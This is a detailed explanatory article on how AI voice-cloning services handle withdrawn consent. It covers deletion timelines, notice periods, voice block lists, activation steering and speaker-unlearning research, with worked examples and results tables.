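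The adapter is the most serious of these leftovers because it encodes the voice. It remains after a customer presses the delete button, and although customers can no longer reach it, a thief or a careless employee might. Workflow Corporation will delete it if the speaker asks by email.

Soniox's *Delete voice* mentions a command that prepares an existing voice for newly released models. A service that works this way may hold several embeddings of one voice, and deletion has to remove all of them. LiveKit's *Privacy Policy* says that the company sends voice samples to the outside speech providers a customer selects. Those providers may hold further copies, so a withdrawal has to reach each of them.

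Deadlines vary widely:

- Fablely's *Voice & Biometric Privacy Notice* sets separate ones. Fablely, a small app that keeps its users' voice models with ElevenLabs, promises to deactivate a voice within 24 hours of an emailed withdrawal and to delete it within seven days.
- Resemble AI deletes within 30 days of the customer's request and confirms the deletion in writing. Its backups last 90 days, so a copy made just before the deletion could survive until about day 120.
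- Listnr AI's *Privacy Policy* gives raw uploads 30 days and generated audio 90 days. The voice model stays until someone asks for its deletion or the account closes, so by default the clone outlives the recording it came from.

An expired permission may not trigger deletion. When a customer's contract ends, Resemble AI archives the voice models in case the customer returns, and keeps them until the customer asks for deletion. If Northside let its subscription lapse, Lopez's clone could stay in storage long after June 30. Deleting a voice also doesn't undo what a company has already learned from it. Under ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, users grant a "perpetual and irrevocable" license to their recordings and voice models, including for developing new products. ElevenLabs promises not to sell a voice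 on its own without permission. Users can opt out of training, but only for the future.

Proof of consent should outlast the clone. Resemble AI keeps a consent recording only as long as the associated voice model, so deleting the model may destroy the evidence while an advertisement that uses the cloned voice is still on the air. A customer should save a copy of the recording before deleting the model. Somebody could also clone the voice from the consent recording, so the service should store it separately from the cloning system, let few people open it, and delete it once the deadline for lawsuits has passed.

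### Notice periods

ElevenLabs lets owners who share a voice in its library promise customers notice before removing it. ElevenLabs' *What is a notice period?* gives a range of three months to two years. Owners can also choose no notice period, in which case everybody loses access as soon as the voice is removed. Owners earn more money with longer periods. After sharing the voice, they can lengthen the period but never shorten it.

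When the owner withdraws, the voice leaves the public library immediately, but customers who had already saved or used it can keep generating new speech until the period the owner chose ends. If an actor chose two years and withdraws on January 1, 2027, those customers could generate new speech in the actor's voice until January 1, 2029. The owner can't end this use early by deleting the voice, because ElevenLabs' *How do I delete a voice I've shared with the Voice Library?* tells them to wait for the period to expire. ACE Studio's *Voice Library Addendum* has much the same rule.

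The notice period is defensible because a company that has built a telephone system around one voice needs time to replace it, and the actor accepted the delay for higher pay. ElevenLabs also notifies affected customers by email and in the app, and gives their software the exact shutdown time. But the same notice period applies to a customer finishing an audiobook and to one whose use of the voice horrifies its owner. ElevenLabs reserves the right to remove any shared voice at any time without notice, but the owner can't demand an immediate stop. A fairer notice period would cover only projects already under way, and would end immediately for a customer who broke the rules.

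Delays can also hurt people who never agreed to be cloned. In November 2024 Rights Alliance (2024), a Danish group that acts for rights holders, had ElevenLabs remove an unauthorized voice clone of David Bateson, an actor known for the *Hitman* games, that some 7,500 users had used. According to the group, clones removed from the public library could stay in users' private libraries for up to two years, which matches the longest notice period. The group had Bateson's clone removed from both. A notice period is a promise by the voice's owner, so it should never have protected copies the owner didn't authorize.

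### Voices made before the checks

A service that introduces a stricter consent check also has to decide what to do with the voices it already has. Speechify left its existing clones alone, which spared honest customers any disruption but also preserved any clone made with a false name. Uberduck was once stricter, announcing that it would remove all the public voices its users had contributed, though users kept private access to the voices they had created.

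A deadline for renewed consent would fall between the two. The service would write to the speakers behind its old voices, starting with the most heavily used, and ask them to complete the current check. It would then disable any voice whose speaker hadn't answered, without deleting it, so that anyone who missed the message could still restore their voice.

Speechify could write to the email addresses from its old consent form, but customers supplied those addresses, so a reply of "yes, that's fine" would prove little. A recording of the speaker correctly saying a set phrase would be much stronger evidence. Some speakers will have died or lost their speech since they agreed, and a strict deadline for confirming consent would take clones away from the people who depend on them most.

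### When someone else consents

A dead person can't read a consent statement, so Workflow Corporation requires permission from whoever holds the rights to the person's voice and likeness. The customer has to work out who that is. If heirs disagree, suspending the voice until they settle the matter seems safer than accepting the first signature received.

It would be better to ask people while they are alive. A consent record could state whether the clone may continue after the speaker's death and who may then withdraw consent. ElevenLabs already offers a similar option to residents of India, who can name a person to exercise their data rights if they die or become incapacitated. There's no obvious reason to limit this option to one country.

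Workflow Corporation accepts a parent or guardian's consent for a child's voice, while ElevenLabs forbids users to submit the voice of anyone under 18. The ban is simpler, but it excludes a child who is about to lose their speech to an illness. A parent's consent should expire no later than the child's eighteenth birthday, and the child should be able to withdraw it sooner. The service can't rely on a voice match to verify the child's request, because a teenager may sound nothing like a recording made at age seven.

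Adults who have lost their speech can often still decide for themselves, and a consent document could record their decision. *Create speaker verification*, from the text-to-speech service BeyondWords, shows that the service accepts such a document with an optional note. The sample note, "Verified by legal team", shows only that somebody vouched for the document. That is weak evidence of an ordinary customer's consent, but a document may be the best place to start when a person can't read a phrase aloud.

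The service could strengthen the consent record by noting who saw the person agree, when, and whether they typed, nodded or used an eye tracker. It could also limit the clone to the speaker's own device and rule out sublicensing, which would make a forged consent document less useful to a fraudster. A relative with legal authority should sign only if the speaker can't communicate a decision at all, especially when that relative stands to earn money from the voice. A speaker who agreed using an eye tracker must be able to withdraw consent the same way.

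## Blocking a voice when speech is generated

Suppose that after Maria Lopez withdraws her consent, the cloning service disables her voice ID, deletes her recordings and lets the backups expire. The next day a stranger uploads a minute of her speech from a podcast. The service treats it as a new voice and issues a new ID, and the general model imitates her as well as before. The service can't tell that she withdrew because it deleted everything about her.

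Speakers can do little themselves to prevent cloning. They can alter a recording before publishing it, so that a system cloning from it produces a different voice. *MUTE* (2026) describes one such method, but it protects only the altered clip. Anyone with another recording of the speaker can clone from that instead, and most people have years of unaltered recordings in circulation.

A strong consent check would stop many of these uploads, but some services ask only for a ticked box, and a stranger can use another cloning tool to fake a spoken consent statement. A block list lets a service refuse particular speakers even when a request includes apparent proof of consent.

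### Comparing a recording with the list

A basic block list works like this:

1. Lopez asks the service to block her voice. The service confirms who she is, computes a speaker embedding from a recording of her, and stores it.
2. When a customer submits a reference recording, the service computes its embedding with the same model.
3. The service compares that embedding with every entry on the list and keeps the highest similarity.
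4. If that similarity reaches the threshold, the service refuses the request or substitutes another voice.

Write e(r) for the embedding of the reference recording r, b₁ to b_N for the N entries on the list, and θ for the threshold. The service blocks the request if

max over i of sim(e(r), bᵢ) ≥ θ

Comparing a voice with 10,000 entries of 192 numbers each takes about two million multiplications, which is negligible next to the computation needed to generate speech. The service should also compare each new entry with the voices it already stores. Otherwise, clones that customers made before Lopez joined the list will keep working.

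The list needs exceptions, because Lopez may leave Northside Books and later sign with another publisher. A valid consent record should override her entry, but only for the user and purposes it names. The service should check that consent more carefully than usual, since a forger would target this exception.

Substituting another voice, unlike refusing, doesn't reveal to a dishonest customer that the requested voice is on the list. But an honest customer may pay for an audiobook in the wrong voice, and the substitute may belong to a real person who never agreed to be used as one. Refusing, with a limit on repeated attempts, is usually better.

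### Whose voices companies block

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) called for a "no-go voice list" to stop people from creating voices too similar to those of prominent figures. ElevenLabs has a list with the same name. An earlier version of its *What are No-Go Voices?* said the list covered political figures, including those active in US and UK elections. ElevenLabs now says it covers "prominent public figures". ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* says the list includes hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities.

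Other companies were slower to act. NPR's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (May 2024) reported that Speechify banned cloning without consent but seemed to have no way to enforce the ban. The Consumer Federation of America later cloned Joe Biden's voice with Speechify Studio, which suggests that the product still had no working block on even a very well-known voice.

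A company can also buy the check. Hive's *Introducing Celebrity Voice Detection Model* advertises a model that compares audio with an index of more than 500 public figures and returns each match with a confidence score. Customers can run it on uploaded recordings and on generated clips before publication. Checking the generated clips may catch a clone whose reference recording was too noisy to match.

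Lopez is unlikely to be on any of these lists. ElevenLabs describes no way for individuals to add themselves, and says only that it is evaluating more voices and wants to work with industry partners. She can complain after a fake is made, since the company promises in *Are there any restrictions on what voices I can upload* to act on known infringements. Starting with famous people is sensible because a fake of them can mislead millions and their recordings are easy to find, but most people who withdraw consent aren't famous.

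Uberduck, which hosted voices that its users contributed, once had a more open list. Voice actors could add themselves by email, through an online form or on its Discord server. An open list needs its own identity check, because otherwise a rival could add a narrator's voice and put the narrator out of work.

Since June 2026, people have also been able to use the Human Consent Registry, a free website where anyone can set terms for how AI uses their name, face and voice (Stanciuc, 2026, *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*). This could spare them from contacting every company separately. But a server that receives an unnamed recording can't look up the speaker's wishes without a voice sample or embedding to compare it with.

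YouTube lets people enroll, but searches for imitations only after somebody has uploaded them. Its likeness detection originally looked for faces, but Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, reported in September that YouTube had added voice to make the matches more accurate. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, wrote that on December 4 YouTube began introducing a tool that finds AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices. The artist then decides whether to request removal. YouTube can tolerate some false matches because a person reviews them, whereas a speech generator has to allow or block a voice within seconds.

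### A filter that replaced almost everyone

Lertpetchpun and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested a simple block list on StyleTTS2, an open speech model. Their filter used a WavLM embedding model to compare each reference recording with every recording of the listed speakers. If any similarity exceeded 0.86, the embedding model's default threshold, the filter replaced the reference with a recording of an unlisted speaker. They then measured how closely the generated speech resembled the original reference.

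They also tested an ideal filter, which knew in advance which references came from listed speakers. These are the results with one person on the list:

| Method | Similarity, unlisted speakers | Similarity, listed speaker | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Filter with threshold 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Filter with perfect knowledge | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well two groups of scores separate. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen output for an unlisted speaker resembles its reference more than a randomly chosen output for a listed speaker does. With s_R for the first score and s_F for the second, and ties counting half:

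AUC = P(s_R > s_F) + ½ P(s_R = s_F)

Suppose three outputs for unlisted speakers score 0.91, 0.86 and 0.70, and three for listed speakers score 0.78, 0.62 and 0.55. There are nine ways to pair one output from each group, and the unlisted speaker's output scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. A good block list should produce a high AUC by leaving unlisted voices intact and changing listed ones.

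The real filter's AUC was at chance. It protected the listed speaker only by replacing nearly everybody else too. With the ideal filter, a replaced voice scored about 0.63 against the original reference, and with the real filter, the unlisted speakers' average fell to the same 0.63. The speech stayed clear, with a word error rate of about 2.5%, so testing only intelligibility would have missed the problem.

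The threshold was far too low for this embedding model. With 15 people listed and no filter, a clone's similarity to the closest *other* person on the list averaged 0.91, while its similarity to its own reference averaged only 0.88. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses each person's average embedding and the second a single recording, but they suggest that no threshold would have worked well with this model.

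Results were similar with longer lists. The real filter's AUC was 0.51 with 15 people listed and 0.49 with 100, while the ideal filter's was 0.91 in both cases. The real filter did slightly better on speakers absent from StyleTTS2's training data, with an AUC of 0.60 for one listed person and 0.57 for 15.

Replacing a voice is therefore easy once the service knows whose it is, but identifying the speaker is harder. Even the ideal filter fell short of 1, because some substitute voices scored fairly close to the person they replaced. Refusing the request would avoid the need for a substitute, but it wouldn't help a service recognize the speaker.

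### Why a long list needs a better matcher

This experiment doesn't show how well the best possible block list would work, because better matchers exist. But a block list needs a more accurate matcher than a consent check does, because it compares each recording with everyone on the list rather than with one other recording, and a single false match is enough to refuse an innocent customer.

If each of the N entries on a blocklist has an independent chance f of a false match, the chance of wrongly refusing an unlisted speaker is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

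| People on the list | f = 1 in 1,000 | f = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 15 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

A false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000 would be excellent for a consent check, but at that rate a service checking a list the size of Hive's would turn away 39% of innocent customers. To keep wrongful refusals below 1% with 500 names, the service needs a rate of about 1 in 50,000 per comparison. It can reach that rate by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more recordings, especially short or noisy ones, of the people it is supposed to protect.

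The comparisons aren't independent, because some people's voices resemble many others and some hardly any. The true refusal rate may therefore be lower than in the table, but the same people will face repeated refusals.

### Steering the model away from a voice

A service can also let the model generate speech but make the voice less like the listed person's. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) propose a method for this called TruS. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing speech. They built TruS on F5-TTS, an open model that turns noise into speech over a series of steps, each with many layers of computation.

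TruS first needs an average speaker to compare with. It runs recordings of 30 permitted speakers through the model and averages their activations at each layer and step. Call this average P, and call the activation for the listed speaker X. The direction in which the listed speaker differs from the average is the steering vector S:

S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives S a length of 1. TruS then subtracts the part of X that lies along this direction, which is called its projection onto S:

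X′ = X − α (X · S) S

The number α sets the strength of the removal. For example, suppose X = (3, 4) and P = (1, 4). The difference is (2, 0), so S = (1, 0) and X · S = 3. With α = 1, TruS would remove everything along S and turn X into (0, 4). Lee and colleagues use α = 1.2, which subtracts more than X has along S and gives (−0.6, 4). They hope the part they remove carries the speaker's identity and the rest carries the words, rhythm and emotion.

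Steering everywhere can damage the speech, so TruS concentrates on the layers where the listed speaker differs most from the average. For each layer, it averages the cosine similarity between X and P over all steps. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these averages and steers only the layers below μ + σ. Within each chosen layer, it acts only at steps where the similarity is below that layer's average. For speakers in the training data, steering every layer lowered the clone's similarity slightly further, from 0.477 to 0.462, but raised the word error rate from 3.25% to 3.71%.

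Lee and colleagues tested ten speakers from the model's training data and ten others:

| Listed speakers | Similarity before | Similarity after | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36% | 3.25% |
| Not in the training data | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03% | 3.26% |

The second row matters more for withdrawal, because most people who object won't be in the training data. The similarity falls by the same 0.18, and about one more word in every 80 is wrong. In a separate test on acted emotional speech, the score for preserved emotion fell only slightly, from 0.732 to 0.723. TruS also needs no training, so a service can act on a new request at once.

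### Whether the steered voice is different enough

A 0.18 drop in similarity is real, but probably not enough for someone who wants their voice blocked. Lee and colleagues measure similarity with ECAPA-TDNN but don't report how two unrelated people score on their version. SpeechBrain, a widely used research toolkit, provides an ECAPA-TDNN model that by default treats two recordings as the same speaker if they score above 0.25. If their version has a similar scale, the steered speech would on average still count as the listed speaker.

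Averages also hide the worst cases. *MUTE* evaluates its own protection method with a more informative measure, the share of clones that a speaker matcher assigns to a different person. A service considering TruS would want the same figure for TruS. It would also want a listening test by people who know the speaker, because a family member may recognize a voice from its rhythm, which TruS tries to preserve.

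The method may also be sensitive to its settings. For speakers in the training data, averaging 30 permitted speakers gave a similarity of 0.477, while averaging 10 or 50 gave clearly worse results of 0.535 and 0.525. Lee and colleagues chose 30 after seeing these results, so the method might do worse for a service with different speakers.

The larger difficulty is that TruS applies only to listed speakers, so the service has to recognize them first. Lee and colleagues propose keeping a pool of embeddings for this, but their results assume that recognition succeeds, so for permitted speakers they repeat the unmodified model's scores. If the recognizer made the same errors as the filter tested in California, TruS would steer almost every customer's cloned voice away from its owner's, and the service would still fully clone any listed speaker the recognizer missed.

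If the service recognizes Lopez reliably, it can refuse to generate her voice, which protects her better than a weakened imitation. Steering makes more sense for doubtful matches, where a refusal might be wrong, but a customer with a similar voice would still get a worse copy of their own voice. Like any filter outside the weights, TruS has no effect if someone runs the model without it.

### Remembering someone who asked to be forgotten

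A block list can protect Lopez only if the service keeps a biometric template of her voice, which may be what she wanted it to delete. The service should therefore let her choose between full erasure, after which it can't recognize new uploads of her voice, and a block, which requires it to keep the template but use it for nothing else.

YouTube's likeness detection is a useful model for the second option. People who enroll agree to biometric processing and submit a government ID and a short video of their face. YouTube keeps the template for up to three years after their last sign-in, and deletes it if they turn the feature off. It immediately discards scan data from faces that match nobody enrolled. A cloning service could treat voices the same way. But Lopez may have no account to sign in to, so the service should contact her before her entry expires, or her protection could end without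 her noticing.

Storing a speaker embedding is less intrusive than storing a recording, but it still carries risk. Some cloning systems generate speech directly from an embedding, so anyone who obtained a block list made with the same encoder could clone the voices on it. The block list should use a separate embedding model whose embeddings can't drive the synthesizer.

The service can't protect the list the way websites protect passwords. A website stores a scrambled version of each password and checks whether a new entry scrambles to exactly the same result. Two recordings of Lopez never produce exactly the same embedding, so the service has to be able to measure how close they are. One option is to multiply every embedding by a secret rotation Q, which changes all the numbers but leaves their similarities intact:

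(Qa) · (Qb) = a · b

If thieves steal the rotated list without Q, they can't readily compare it with embeddings they compute themselves. The service can then choose a new rotation without asking anyone for another recording. This protection fails if the thieves also get Q, so the service has to store Q separately from the list.

When a service upgrades to a different embedding model, the old entries on its blocklist stop working. If it has deleted the original recordings, it has to ask everyone on the list for a new one, which some may no longer be able to give. Keeping the recordings avoids this but gives thieves something much more valuable to steal. Running the old matcher alongside the new one may be the best compromise, at least until people have had time to enroll again.

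An allow list refuses every voice that the service hasn't approved, so the service doesn't have to keep templates of people who have left. In July 2026, Speechify opened its simba-3.2 model to cloned voices but required its own approval for each one. It left two other models without an approval step. Manual review is slow, and a reviewer who has never heard Lopez can't recognize her voice, so the list's reliability depends on the evidence of consent behind each approval.

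### People who sound like someone on the list

A block list may stop people from using their own voices because they sound like someone on the list. Siblings often sound alike, and strangers can too. Safeguards "may mistakenly block good actors", according to ElevenLabs' *Safety*. A wrongful refusal is a nuisance for most customers, but someone about to lose their speech could lose the chance to preserve their voice.

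Part of the difficulty is deciding whether the list protects the person who was recorded or the sound of a voice. Uberduck's rules protected the person recorded, so they allowed a voice model made from an impression of a character if the impressionist wasn't on the list, even if the character's original actor was. ElevenLabs says its safeguard restricts clones that "approximate" the voices of public figures, which protects the sound and could block a clone made from a skilled impressionist's recordings.

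Protecting the sound of a voice makes some sense for celebrities, because a voice that merely resembles a celebrity's can mislead audiences. The Associated Press reported that viewers of the videos in the Tsuda case often noted how much the narrator sounded like the actor. But the narrower rule is fairer for private people. Lopez has a strong claim to stop others from cloning her recordings, but she doesn't clearly have a right to stop a stranger who happens to sound like her from using their own voice.

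The service can't determine from a speaker embedding which of these situations it faces, so it should check further when a voice matches a private person's entry. The customer could read a new phrase on a video call and show an identity document. If they aren't the person in the entry, the service can record an exception for their voice and account so they don't have to repeat the check every time.

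The service could also ask Lopez whether she made the request, without telling her who did. That would quickly settle cases where she is trying to clone herself again. If she says no, the request may still come from someone who sounds like her, so the service shouldn't refuse it permanently on her answer alone. Anyone who can show that the voice is their own should be able to use it, however much it sounds like hers.

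## Removing a speaker's voice from the model itself

Speaker unlearning changes the model's weights so that the model no longer imitates Maria Lopez, even when somebody supplies her recording. The goal is to protect her without storing a template of her voice or relying on a filter that others can remove.

The forget set contains the people the model must stop imitating. The retain set contains everyone else, including people the model has never heard. Write θ⁻(x, y) for the speech that the changed model produces from a reference recording x and a text y. The goal has two parts:

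- If x comes from a retain speaker, θ⁻(x, y) is the text y in that speaker's voice, as before.
- If x comes from a forget speaker, θ⁻(x, y) is the text y in a different voice.

The second part requires the model to produce clear speech in another voice. Noise would protect Lopez just as well, but researchers count it as a failure, and a model that produces noise for her tends to produce worse speech for other speakers too.

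### Why leaving a speaker out is not enough

"Unlearning" originally meant removing the effect of particular training data from a model. With generative models, people also use the word to mean suppressing particular outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that these are different goals. Retraining a model from scratch without the data removes the data's effect, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce the unwanted outputs, because the model can generalize from the rest of its training data. For example, a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man might still draw something that looks like him.

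VoiceBox could still imitate ten people after it was retrained without their recordings. Kim and colleagues had first trained it on about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 people, including the ten. Retraining without the ten lowered the average similarity of their clones to their real voices only from 0.708 to 0.687. Continuing to train the original model on everyone except the ten instead gave a similarity of 0.675, which is only slightly lower.

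Lopez could therefore make two separate requests. If she objects to the use of her data, she could ask the developer to leave her recordings out of the next model. If she objects to being cloned, she needs suppression, which is what speaker unlearning does despite its name. Speaker unlearning may not satisfy a legal demand for erasure, because it changes how the model responds to her voice but leaves most of what the model learned from her recordings in place.

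### Training the model to ignore a recording

The best-known method is Teacher-Guided Unlearning, which Kim and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It relies on VoiceBox's ability to speak a text without any reference recording. In that case the voice depends on the random noise from which the model starts, so each attempt produces a different one. The training works like this:

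1. The developer makes two copies of the original model. One, the teacher, never changes. The other, the student, will become the new model.
2. The teacher receives the transcript of a forget speaker's recording, but not the recording, and speaks it in a random voice.
3. The student receives the same transcript together with the forget speaker's recording. The developer adjusts its weights so that its output moves toward the teacher's.
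4. In between, the student practices on retain speakers in the ordinary way, with their real speech as the target.

VoiceBox produces speech by moving gradually from noise to sound, so the training corrects the direction of that movement. Let x₀ be the noise, x̄ the teacher's speech, and t a moment between 0 and 1. Leaving out a very small constant, the student sees the mixture w = (1 − t)x₀ + t x̄, and the correct direction is x̄ − x₀. If v is the direction the student predicts from the mixture, the text y and the forget speaker's recording x_f, the loss is the average squared error:

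L_forget = average of ‖(x̄ − x₀) − v(w, y, x_f)‖²

For a single number in the sound grid, with noise of 2 and a target of 6, the correct direction is 4, and predicting 3 costs (4 − 3)² = 1. The loss for retain speakers, L_retain, has the same form, with the speaker's real recording in place of x̄. The developer minimizes a weighted sum of the two:

L = λ L_retain + (1 − λ) L_forget, with λ = 0.2

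Forgetting and protecting other speakers carry equal weight overall if the losses are averaged over all training samples. The forgetting loss has a weight of 0.8 and the loss that protects other speakers has a weight of 0.2, but Kim and colleagues drew only about 20% of the samples from the speakers to be forgotten (0.8 × 20% = 0.2 × 80%).

The method works because x̄ is unrelated to the voice in x_f. The student can't predict the teacher's random voice from the recording, so it does best by ignoring the recording. It must still tell forget speakers from retain speakers, though, because it needs the recording for retain speakers. A block list recognizes a speaker using a stored template, while the new model does this somewhere inside its weights. Lopez's template can be deleted, but the new model still holds some information about her, even if only that it should treat her voice differently.

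A simpler way to give Lopez another voice is to train the model always to raise her pitch. Kim and colleagues reject this because a malicious user could lower the pitch again and recover the original. Any fixed disguise has this weakness to some degree, while a random voice leaves nothing consistent to reverse. But a random voice has a small privacy drawback that a fixed one would not, because if the same recording produces a new voice every time, an observer can guess that the person in it asked for removal.

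### Results on VoiceBox

Kim and colleagues picked ten forget speakers at random, with about 20 minutes of speech each. They kept five minutes per person for testing and trained on the rest. The retain speakers in the test came from a separate collection and were new to the model. Each clone used a three-second reference.

| Method | Similarity, forget speakers | Similarity, retain speakers | Word error rate, forget speakers | Word error rate, retain speakers |
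|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Retraining without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| KL method | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Teacher-Guided Unlearning performs much better than the other methods. Its score of 0.169 is within the normal range for two strangers but toward the top, since about three-quarters of the real pairs of strangers that Kim and colleagues measured scored below 0.17. *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, gives more generous limits based on 200 real pairs. It counts a voice as forgotten below 0.32, roughly the top of the range for strangers, and as retained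 above 0.46, roughly the bottom of the range for one person. Teacher-Guided and Sample-Guided Unlearning meet both limits, while gradient reversal meets neither.

Gradient reversal changes the model's weights to increase its error on forget speakers, whereas ordinary training changes them to reduce error. Because the error has no upper limit, the training keeps increasing it, which damages abilities the model uses for every speaker. The KL method has a similar flaw. It makes the changed model's output for forget speakers as different as possible from the original's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The easiest way to maximize this difference is to stop producing speech. A speech recognizer got nearly half the words wrong, and Kim and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to produce noise for forget speakers.

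Sample-Guided Unlearning, their own alternative that needs less computation, gives the model a definite target without using a teacher model. It joins a forget speaker's recording to a retain speaker's, hides the retain speaker's part, and trains the model to fill it in. The model thus learns to continue a forget speaker's recording in someone else's voice. But VoiceBox normally fills a gap using the sound on both sides, and here it has sound on only one side. Hiding a stretch in the middle would instead teach it to blend two people's tempo and rhythm. Either way the training is unnatural, which probably explains why the model then reproduces retain speakers' voices much less closely.

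In a test, 25 listeners also heard the difference. After Teacher-Guided Unlearning, their ratings of how closely clones resembled the forget speakers fell from 4.44 to 1.28 on a five-point scale, close to the minimum of 1. Ratings for retain speakers rose slightly, from 4.47 to 4.67. The sentences generated for forget speakers also sounded somewhat worse than before, by 0.45 on a scale from −3 to 3, while the loss for retain speakers was a negligible 0.02.

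Encouragingly, the Teacher-Guided model can still clone people who sound like a forget speaker, whereas a block list tends to refuse them. Kim and colleagues tested retain recordings that had a similarity above 0.40 to some forget speaker's recording. The unchanged model cloned these voices with a similarity of 0.637, compared with 0.622 for the Teacher-Guided model and only 0.411 for Sample-Guided Unlearning. But a similarity of 0.40 is a little below the usual range for one person, so the test doesn't show what would happen to an identical twin.

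The change also made the model slightly worse at repairing noisy recordings, and the voices it produced without a reference matched the variety of real speech less closely. In the first tenth of training, the model lost most of its ability to imitate forget speakers, but also some of its ability to imitate retain speakers. Most of the remaining training went into recovering the retain speakers' voices, so a developer who stopped as soon as Lopez's voice was gone would release a model that was worse at imitating them.

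Lopez also has to provide fifteen minutes of speech. An audiobook narrator can easily supply that, but a private person may be reluctant to record so much for a company when they want it to remove their voice from its model. The developer can at least delete the recordings after training.

### Measuring whether the voices are random

A low similarity score doesn't show that the replacement voices vary. Kim and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called spk-ZRF, short for "speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting". For each test sentence, they generate one clip with the changed model and a reference recording, and another with the original model and no reference. They compute a speaker embedding for each clip and convert it into a probability distribution, meaning a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. Call the two distributions P and Q. The score is

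spk-ZRF = 1 − average of JSD(P, Q)

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. It compares each distribution with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the changed model's voices are about as random as those the original produces on its own. For speakers the model should forget, Teacher-Guided Unlearning raised the score from 0.846 to 0.871 and Sample-Guided Unlearning raised it to 0.866, while gradient reversal (0.842) and the KL method (0.810) lowered it. For speakers the model should retain, the score should not change, and with Teacher-Guided Unlearning it stayed at 0.857.

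These numbers are hard to interpret because the original model scores 0.846 while faithfully cloning the people it is supposed to forget. The total improvement is therefore 0.025.

More seriously, the measure can give a better score to a model that always uses the same voice. Suppose voices were single numbers and a random voice was either −1 or 1, with equal chances. Two random voices would differ by 0 half the time and by 2 the other half, for an average squared difference of 2. A model that always answered with 0, the average voice, would differ from every random voice by 1, for an average squared difference of 1. It would therefore look closer to random than a truly random model does. The Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like a squared difference when distributions are close together. A more direct test would be to generate many clips from one forget speaker's recording and measure how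 much the voices in them resemble each other.

### One, fifteen and a hundred speakers

On VoiceBox, similarity hardly changed with the number of speakers removed. It was 0.164 after removing one speaker, 0.159 after three and 0.169 after ten. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried to remove up to 100 speakers from StyleTTS2 and had much more difficulty.

They call the task "poisoning" because it aims to condition the model against a certain behavior, not to delete data. They retrained only the part of StyleTTS2 that generates a numerical description of the speaker's voice and style. Half the time during training, they replaced a retain speaker's reference recording with a forget speaker's but kept the retain speaker as the target. The model thus learned to produce a permitted speaker's voice when given a forget speaker's recording.

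They tried two sources for the target. In their version of the Teacher-Guided method, a frozen copy of the original model generates the target. In Encoder-Guided Poisoning, StyleTTS2's built-in encoder computes it directly from a real recording of the retain speaker. The second source was generally better, probably because a teacher adds its own errors to the target.

They also tested a triplet loss, which pushes the output away from forget speakers explicitly. Let z be the student's description of the voice, z_target the permitted speaker's and z_neg a forget speaker's:

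L_triplet = max(0, ‖z − z_target‖² − ‖z − z_neg‖² + 0.3)

The loss reaches zero once the output's squared distance to the permitted voice is at least 0.3 less than its squared distance to the forbidden one. For example, if those distances are 0.5 and 0.6, the loss is 0.2 and training keeps adjusting the model. If the first distance falls to 0.2, the loss is zero and the adjustment stops.

The table gives results for people in StyleTTS2's training data. An AUC of 0.5 means the model treats forget and retain speakers alike, and 1 means perfect separation.

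| Forget speakers | Method | Similarity, forget speakers | Similarity, retain speakers | AUC | Word error rate, forget speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teacher-Guided | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 2.6% |
| 1 | Encoder-Guided | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| 1 | Encoder-Guided with triplet loss | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 7.9% |
| 15 | Teacher-Guided | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 2.7% |
| 15 | Encoder-Guided | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 2.9% |
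| 15 | Encoder-Guided with triplet loss | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 3.9% |
| 100 | Teacher-Guided | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 2.8% |
| 100 | Encoder-Guided | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 2.9% |
| 100 | Encoder-Guided with triplet loss | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 5.3% |

With one forget speaker, the triplet loss separates the groups better than a filter with perfect knowledge did (0.90), but it damages the speech. The word error rate nearly triples, and an automatic estimate of naturalness falls from 4.27 to 3.38 on a five-point scale. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that the loss pushes the description outside the range of natural voices, so the rest of the model receives input unlike anything in its training data. Part of the high AUC may therefore come from speech that doesn't closely resemble anyone's voice.

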